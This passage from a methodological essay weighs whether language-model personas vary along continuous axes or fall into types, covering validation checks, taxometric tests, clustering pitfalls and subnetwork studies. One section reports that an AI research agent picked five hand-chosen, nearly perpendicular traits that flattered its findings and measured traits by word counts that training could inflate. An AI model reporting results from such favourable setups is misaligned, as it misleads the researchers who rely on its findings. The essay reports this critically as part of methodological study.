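The second check tends to make an axis look worse than it is, because each half has fewer personas than the full sample. If the errors in the two halves are independent, the cosine between their axes is roughly the square of each one's cosine with the real axis. In the example with 400 personas, the cosine between the two halves' axes would be only about 0.42. Its square root, 0.65, estimates each half's cosine with the real axis, while the full sample's is 0.77. With 50 personas, the cosine between the halves' axes would be about 0.05.

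Before comparing the halves, the researcher has to match the order and signs of their components. When two components explain similar amounts of variation, comparing the planes they span is better than comparing the individual axes.

Agreement between layers of a model is a weaker test. *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection For Modulation* (2026) compares how three principal components ranked personas across the layers of two models, and reports average rank correlations of 0.85, 0.70 and 0.70. This suggests that the result doesn't depend on the choice of layer. But every layer processes the same texts, so a quirk of those texts could appear in every layer.

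The third check can shuffle the data in two ways. The simpler way randomly reassigns values among the personas, separately for each dimension. This removes every relationship between dimensions, including those that come from grammar or topic rather than character. The stricter way keeps each text's activations intact and reassigns whole texts to made-up personas, so that each made-up persona still answers every question once. If the made-up personas produce components as strong as the real personas do, the components don't reflect character.

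The fourth check is usually a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws as many personas as the original sample contained, allowing repeats. *Calibrated to Whom?* drew 4,000 such samples from 12 matched profiles to calculate some of its margins of error. With so few personas, bootstrap intervals are slightly too narrow. For a simple average, a 95 percent bootstrap interval is about 15 percent narrower than the standard one based on the t-distribution. The paper also warns that its profiles are not a sample of people or of possible persona wordings, so its intervals don't cover those sources of variation.

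For axes, leaving out a random fifth of the personas each time may be safer than bootstrapping, because the bootstrap counts repeated personas as identical characters, which can make a component look stronger than it is. Leaving out one persona at a time would also reveal a case like the auctioneer.

Testing a second model can show whether an axis is specific to the first, but averages over many personas can hide differences between models. In *Stable Personas*, the choice of model accounted for only 2.6 percent of the variation in observers' ratings, because the personas differed so much from one another. But ratings of the moderate-intensity personas averaged 10.0 when Claude played them and 18.6 when GPT 5.1 did.

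A biased list of personas can produce similar axes in every model, so repeating the analysis with a new list can reveal a bias that repeating it on a new model would miss. Lu and colleagues' second analysis, which used traits instead of roles, is therefore important evidence for the Assistant-like first component. The minor components don't yet have comparable support.

### Five traits, then ten

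In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) describe a persona study whose results changed when the sample grew. Before *Persona Cartography* was public, they gave its research question to an AI agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days and $3,000 of credit for model use. David Africa, who co-wrote *Persona Cartography*, then reviewed what the agent wrote.

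The agent had fine-tuned models towards five traits (formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical) and treated each change in the weights as a direction. It reported that repeated training on one trait gave more similar directions than training on different traits, and that different traits shared little variation. Africa wrote in a review that the five traits "appear hand-picked" and that the results did not extend to a set of ten. The agent's own automated reviewer had also called the traits "the friendliest possible case" because the agent had chosen nearly perpendicular ones.

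Five traits form 10 pairs and ten traits form 45, so a larger set has many more chances to include two that overlap, like the calm and dependable directions that Feng and colleagues found. Someone who picks five traits because they seem different will tend to find little overlap among them.

This evidence is limited to one remark in a review, without figures, by someone who had written a competing paper and knew that an AI agent had written this one. But Africa's proposed remedy is sensible regardless. He asks whether the results would hold for traits chosen at random, or for traits chosen deliberately to make the results fail. Drawing traits at random from a long list would also come closer to the independent sampling that the formula for recovering an axis assumes.

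The study had another problem, which adding more traits would not have fixed. The agent measured each trait mainly by counting words from a list associated with that trait, so training a model on text full of those words could raise its score for that trait without changing anything else about its character.

### Types need data too

The overfitting objection also applies to types. The 16 MBTI types, like an axis with a fixed formula, need no fitting if a researcher takes their definitions from the test. But the researcher does need data to learn how personas of each type behave.

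If Shigemura's 152 texts were spread evenly over the 16 types, each type would have 9.5 texts, from about three sessions. If the 47 sessions fell into types at random, about one type would probably have none. In practice, more types would be empty, because language models tend to get the same few types.

Describing texts with four continuous scores uses the data more efficiently, because every text contributes to the estimate for every score. Studying the four letters separately has the same advantage. Comparing all introverts with all extraverts would set 76 texts against 76, while comparing INTJs with ENTJs would set 9.5 against 9.5. If the texts were independent, the second comparison would have a margin of error 2.8 times as large.

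Predicting a quantity such as reply length takes 16 averages with types, but only five numbers with scores, a baseline and one effect for each of the four scores. The extra numbers let types account for combinations of traits. For example, introverted thinkers might write much longer replies than the separate effects of introversion and thinking would add up to. A researcher who suspects such combinations can add the six products of pairs of scores, which brings the total to 11 numbers, still fewer than 16.

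Types derived from data can be unstable even when the data stay the same. *Beyond the Rabbit Hole* (2026), a study of the QAnon conspiracy theory's effect on relationships, sorts people into six types with a statistical method that starts from random values. The researchers ran the method five times with different starting values and matched the most similar types across runs. A score for the overall quality of the six types hardly changed, but for four of the types, the average cosine similarity between matched versions was only 0.59 to 0.71. The researchers advise caution about results that involve the less stable types. All five runs used the same documents, so a new sample of people would probably have changed the types more.

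## Testing whether characters fall into separate types

People can call someone an "introvert" without believing that introverts are a separate group, just as they call someone "tall" although height varies continuously. The MBTI's publisher makes the stronger claim that its types are separate, comparing them to handedness. For language models, the equivalent claim is that personas form a few clusters with little between them. Coordinates can help test this, because any separate groups should show up in a persona space.

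*A conceptual and psychometric framework for distinguishing categories and dimensions* sets out two requirements for a category. Its members must be alike, and they must differ from non-members in kind, not just in degree. The framework also allows combinations of categories and dimensions. For example, assistants and fictional characters might be separate categories of personas, while warmth varies by degree within each.

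### Peaks, bell curves and taxometrics

The simplest test is to plot the scores and look for a gap, but groups can exist without one. If two equally large groups have normally distributed scores with the same spread, the combined plot has two peaks only when their averages are more than two standard deviations apart. A gap can also come from the choice of personas, since a list of pirates and accountants may leave an empty region that a longer list would fill.

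A mixture model treats the data as several overlapping bell curves and estimates the centre, spread and share of each. Adding curves never worsens the best possible fit, so researchers penalise the extra parameters, often with the Bayesian information criterion:

BIC = k ln(n) − 2 ln(L)

Here k is the number of parameters, n the number of cases and L the likelihood, or how probable the data are under the model. The model with the lowest BIC is preferred. In three dimensions, a single group needs 9 parameters, while three groups with their own covariance matrices need 29, including two for the group sizes. With 152 independent texts, the penalty for the extra 20 parameters is about 100, so the three-group model has the lower BIC only if its ln(L) is higher by more than about 50.

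One smooth but lopsided distribution may need two or three bell curves to match its shape, so a better fit with several bell curves doesn't prove that there are several types. Large samples make this mistake more likely, because the penalty for extra parameters grows only with the logarithm of the sample size. In five dimensions, each extra group adds 21 parameters. With 1.5 million people, raising ln(L) by just 0.0001 per person is enough to offset the penalty for them.

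Taxometric analysis compares the two structures more directly. The American psychologist Paul Meehl and his colleagues developed it to detect a taxon, which *Illustration of Step-Wise Latent Class Modeling With Covariates and Taxometric Analysis* defines as a pure category with distinct boundaries. One of its procedures, MAXCOV, needs three measures of the proposed type. The researcher sorts people by the first measure, divides them into slices, and calculates the covariance of the other two measures within each slice. If there are two groups, and the measures are unrelated inside each group, then:

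covariance = p(1 − p) × D₁ × D₂

Here p is the share of the slice that belongs to the first group, and D₁ and D₂ are the differences between the groups' averages. If both differences are 2, the covariance is 0.08 in a slice where 2 percent of people belong to the first group and 1 in a slice where half do. The covariance therefore peaks where the groups are evenly mixed. If people vary along a continuum instead, it stays roughly level across slices.

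Skewed scores can produce a similar peak without any groups. Researchers now guard against this by simulating two datasets with the same skew and correlations as the real one, one with two groups and one without. They then compare how well each simulated curve matches the real curve:

fit index = continuous error / (continuous error + two-group error)

A value of 0.5 means that a continuum and a taxon fit equally well. Researchers usually read values below 0.45 as evidence for a continuum and values above 0.55 as evidence for a taxon. *Dimensional Latent Structure of Callous-Unemotional Traits in German Adolescents*, which studied traits such as a lack of guilt and empathy, found an average of 0.316 and concluded that these traits vary by degree.

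### Clusters in an even spread

Many clustering algorithms return groups whether or not any exist. K-means, for example, starts with a chosen number of centres, assigns each point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes.

Suppose twelve personas have warmth scores of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 12. The best division into three groups is 1–4, 5–8 and 9–12. A researcher could call these groups cold, moderate and warm, and each would have a believable average member. The algorithm would also divide an evenly filled square or cube into patches.

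The silhouette score measures how well each point fits its group:

silhouette = (b − a) / the larger of a and b

Here a is the point's average distance from the rest of its own group, and b is its average distance from the nearest other group. The persona with a score of 6 is on average 1.33 from the rest of its own group and 3.5 from the cold group, so its silhouette is 0.62. The persona with a score of 4, at the edge of its group, has a silhouette of only 0.20. The average for all twelve is 0.50, and it rises to 0.59 as the number of evenly spaced personas increases, so a fairly high average silhouette can occur without any gaps between groups.

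### Evidence from people

Distributions of MBTI scores generally do not have two peaks. Bess and Harvey (2002), in *Bimodal Score Distributions and the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator*, examined the scores of about 12,000 people and traced earlier reports of two peaks to the scoring software, which approximated each continuous scale with only 10 points. When they used 50 points, the scores bunched in the middle. Overlapping groups can also produce one peak, so this result alone doesn't rule out types, but it removes one of the main arguments for them.

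Taxometric studies also mostly favour continua over categories. *Categories versus dimensions in personality and psychopathology* (Haslam, Holland and Kuppens, 2012) reviewed 311 findings from 177 articles, with a combined sample of 533,377 people. It found that 38.9 percent of the findings supported a category, but the proportion was much lower in more recent work. *Dimensions over categories* (Haslam, McGrath and colleagues, 2020) analysed 317 findings that used the fit index, and those supporting a continuum outnumbered those supporting a category by five to one. Studies that used the index were 4.88 times as likely to favour a continuum as studies that didn't, after adjusting for differences in subject. Many of the older categories were therefore probably spurious.

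The six most plausible categories in the 2020 analysis included autism, problem gambling and alcohol use disorder, and none was an ordinary personality trait. The evidence on the MBTI's own preferences is more limited. Up to 2018, few taxometric studies had tested Jungian types, and none had used simulated comparison data.

These studies mostly test one characteristic at a time, but types could still exist as combinations of several traits. *A robust data-driven approach identifies four personality types* (Gerlach, Farb and colleagues, 2018) looked for such combinations in Big Five data from more than 1.5 million people. According to Northwestern University's *What's Your Type*, standard clustering first gave 16 types. William Revelle, a co-author who "believed there were no types at all", considered that result ridiculous and asked for a better analysis. The team then kept only the clusters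 where people were more densely packed than chance would predict. Four remained in all four datasets, which the team called average, reserved, self-centred and role model.

Replication across datasets makes it unlikely that these dense regions are accidents of one sample. But a region can be denser than expected by chance without being separate from its surroundings. The chance level came from data in which the traits were unrelated, so correlation alone can raise a region's density above it. Suppose two traits have a correlation of 0.2 and form a smooth bell-shaped cloud with a single peak. The density at the point one standard deviation above average on both traits is then 21 percent higher than it would be if the traits were unrelated.

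In *On “New” Personality Types*, Ones and Wiernik argue that the four clusters give no compelling reason to abandon continuous dimensions. They advise organisations that find similar clusters to check whether membership predicts anything relevant to work. This is a sensible standard for language models too, as long as membership must predict something that trait scores don't.

### The clusters in Shigemura's space

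Shigemura recommends continuous positions rather than types but also reports "three clear clusters". Repeatedly merging the closest groups of texts produced clusters of 49, 58 and 45 texts, which match the Observers, Resonators and Constructors. Shigemura calls the clusters well separated, with an average silhouette of 0.67.

That silhouette is only slightly above the 0.59 for an evenly filled line cut into thirds, which is a reasonable comparison because most of the variation in this space lies along one component. The centroids and spreads in Shigemura's paper imply a silhouette closer to 0.5, if it was calculated with ordinary Euclidean distance. The Observer centroid is 3.6 standard deviations from the Constructor centroid and 3.7 from the Resonator centroid, measured along the lines that join them. The centres of neighbouring thirds of an evenly filled line are 3.5 standard deviations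 apart. These figures would fit a continuum with two cuts nearly as well as three separate groups.

The other main figure is an adjusted Rand index of 0.81, which compares the clusters with labels that Shigemura assigned by hand. The index considers every pair of texts and checks whether the two classifications agree on putting them together:

adjusted index = (agreement − chance agreement) / (maximum agreement − chance agreement)

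The index of agreement is 1 for identical classifications and about 0 for unrelated ones. It can be high even when there are no gaps between groups, because two people may divide a continuum at similar points. If someone grouped the twelve warmth scores as 1–4, 5–9 and 10–12, the index of agreement with k-means would be 0.74. Shigemura's figure also conflicts with the paper's statement that 89 percent of the texts ended up in the right cluster, because with groups of these sizes that percentage allows an index of at most about 0.76.

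A more basic problem is that Shigemura described the three groups before defining the axes, and used the same features for both. Resonators address the reader and ask rhetorical questions, and the Loneliness–Resonance axis counts both. Constructors favour words such as "structure", "system" and "parameter", which raise the logic score, while Resonators typically use "heart" and "feel", which raise the emotion score. Texts that Shigemura sorted by these features were bound to end up in different parts of the space. A fairer test would use features that were not used to describe the groups, and compare the result with texts simulated from a continuous distribution with no separate groups.

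### Personality subnetworks

If different personas used different parts of a model, that could be evidence for types. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model Secretly Contains Personality Subnetworks*, looked for such parts without training the model further. They gave a model example answers for each MBTI type and recorded the average strength of its activations. They then scored each weight by multiplying its size by the strength of the activation it acts on, kept the highest-scoring weights and switched off the rest. The pattern of remaining weights is called a mask.

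One version of the method, which switched off 60 percent of the weights in Llama 2 13B, produced the requested type 75 percent of the time. But the masks, which specify the weights to keep, were nearly identical for different types. Masks for introverts and extraverts differed in 1.34 percent of their entries, and masks for sensing and intuitive types in 0.75 percent. Two masks that each kept a random 40 percent of the weights would differ in 48 percent of their entries.

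Neighbouring types were also hard to separate. INFJ and INFP activations had a cosine similarity of 0.988 near the top of the model, and attempts to switch between these two types failed. In any case, the 16 masks can't show that there are 16 natural types, because Ye and colleagues supplied the types along with the examples. Dividing extraversion into 16 narrow bands and supplying examples of each would also produce 16 masks.

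Xu and colleagues cite Ye and colleagues' work as evidence that opposing traits have "minimally overlapping" subnetworks. That description fits a second method in the work, contrastive pruning, which compares two opposing personas and assigns each weight to the one for which it scores higher, so the two sets of weights can't overlap. Ye and colleagues caution that this rule doesn't imply that the activations or the complete subnetworks are separate.

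The results of another of their experiments look more like gradation. They used an INFP mask to switch off some of Llama 3 8B's weights, and the model then gave 15 perceiving answers and 4 judging ones on a personality test. Restoring the weights in one part of layer 25 changed this to 9 and 10, and doing the same in layer 3 changed it to 6 and 13. Partly undoing the mask therefore moved the score part of the way back.

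The masking method can also reduce weights instead of setting them to zero. Reducing them in small steps would show whether the scores change gradually or jump suddenly to those of another type.

### Sudden switches and halfway characters

Models can change character abruptly. Narrow fine-tuning can produce what Beckmann and Butlin call a "broadly coherent 'evil' persona", and Qwen's position dropped at once when it took on the role of an insider-trading broker. A model can evidently adopt a whole character easily, instead of changing one trait at a time.

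These cases are weak evidence for types, however, because the instructions or training data also changed abruptly. A large change in either can move a persona a long way across a continuous space. A jump would be stronger evidence if it followed a tiny change in the instructions, especially if many different starting characters jumped to the same few places.

Average scores are ambiguous evidence that characters vary by degree. Serapio-García and colleagues could request nine levels of a trait, and Feng and colleagues raised nervousness in stages by steering. But a middling average for nervousness could mean that every reply is moderately nervous or that about half are very nervous and the rest are calm. The smooth curves that Mukherjee and colleagues found for unsafe advice are ambiguous too, because a model that gives such advice half the time might be alternating between two characters.

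The halfway personas that Xu and colleagues created are better evidence, because the coherence score compares separate replies. Halfway along the geodesic, the replies were nearly as similar to one another as the replies at the ends. If the model had been alternating between two very different characters, the similarity should have fallen much further. It did fall sharply halfway along the straight line. Models therefore seem able to play many intermediate characters, but some mixtures of activations don't produce a stable one.

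The same study found denser and sparser regions of persona space, but a different choice of personas could fill the sparse regions or thin out the dense ones. Xu and colleagues chose most of theirs to cover a range of professions, backgrounds and values, and gave priority to rare combinations of traits when they added literary characters.

### A proper test on models

Psychologists sample people who already exist, whereas researchers can create new personas by writing prompts. Asking whether personas form types therefore means asking both whether the characters that models show in ordinary use fall into groups and whether a model can play a character between two others when asked.

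Answering the first question requires a large sample of real conversations, chosen without regard to personality. Researchers should score behaviour or activations, since questionnaire answers predict behaviour poorly. They should count each persona once, however many texts it wrote. They could then run a taxometric analysis and compare the results with simulated continuous data. The measures need to distinguish the proposed groups clearly, and the German study required an average difference of at least 1.25 standard deviations on each measure. Any groups should also reappear in new conversations and other models.

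To answer the second question, a researcher could write 21 prompts that lead in small steps from a conflict-avoiding paediatrician to a combative lawyer, collect 50 replies to each, and have judges score every reply for combativeness. If the model can play the intermediate characters, the scores for each prompt should cluster around one peak, which moves gradually from prompt to prompt. If it can play only the two original characters, the scores should form two peaks that stay in place while one shrinks and the other grows.

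The spread of the scores gives a simple check. If the model alternates equally between two characters whose averages are d standard deviations apart, the variance of the replies is:

variance halfway = variance at the ends × (1 + d²/4)

With d = 3, the variance more than triples. If the model instead plays one intermediate character, the variance should stay about the same. The researcher could also go up through the steps and back down within a single conversation. If the model switches to the lawyer at step 14 on the way up but doesn't return to the paediatrician until step 7 on the way down, it tends to stay in the character it is already playing, as expected if the characters are separate types.

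Finally, the researcher should test whether the types add anything to the coordinates by predicting some new behaviour, such as how often a persona refuses a request, first from the coordinates alone and then from the coordinates and the type together. The first model should allow for curved relationships, because otherwise the type may improve predictions only by approximating a curve. If the type still improves predictions for new personas, it contains information that the coordinates don't. Otherwise, it may still be a convenient name for a region of the coordinate space.
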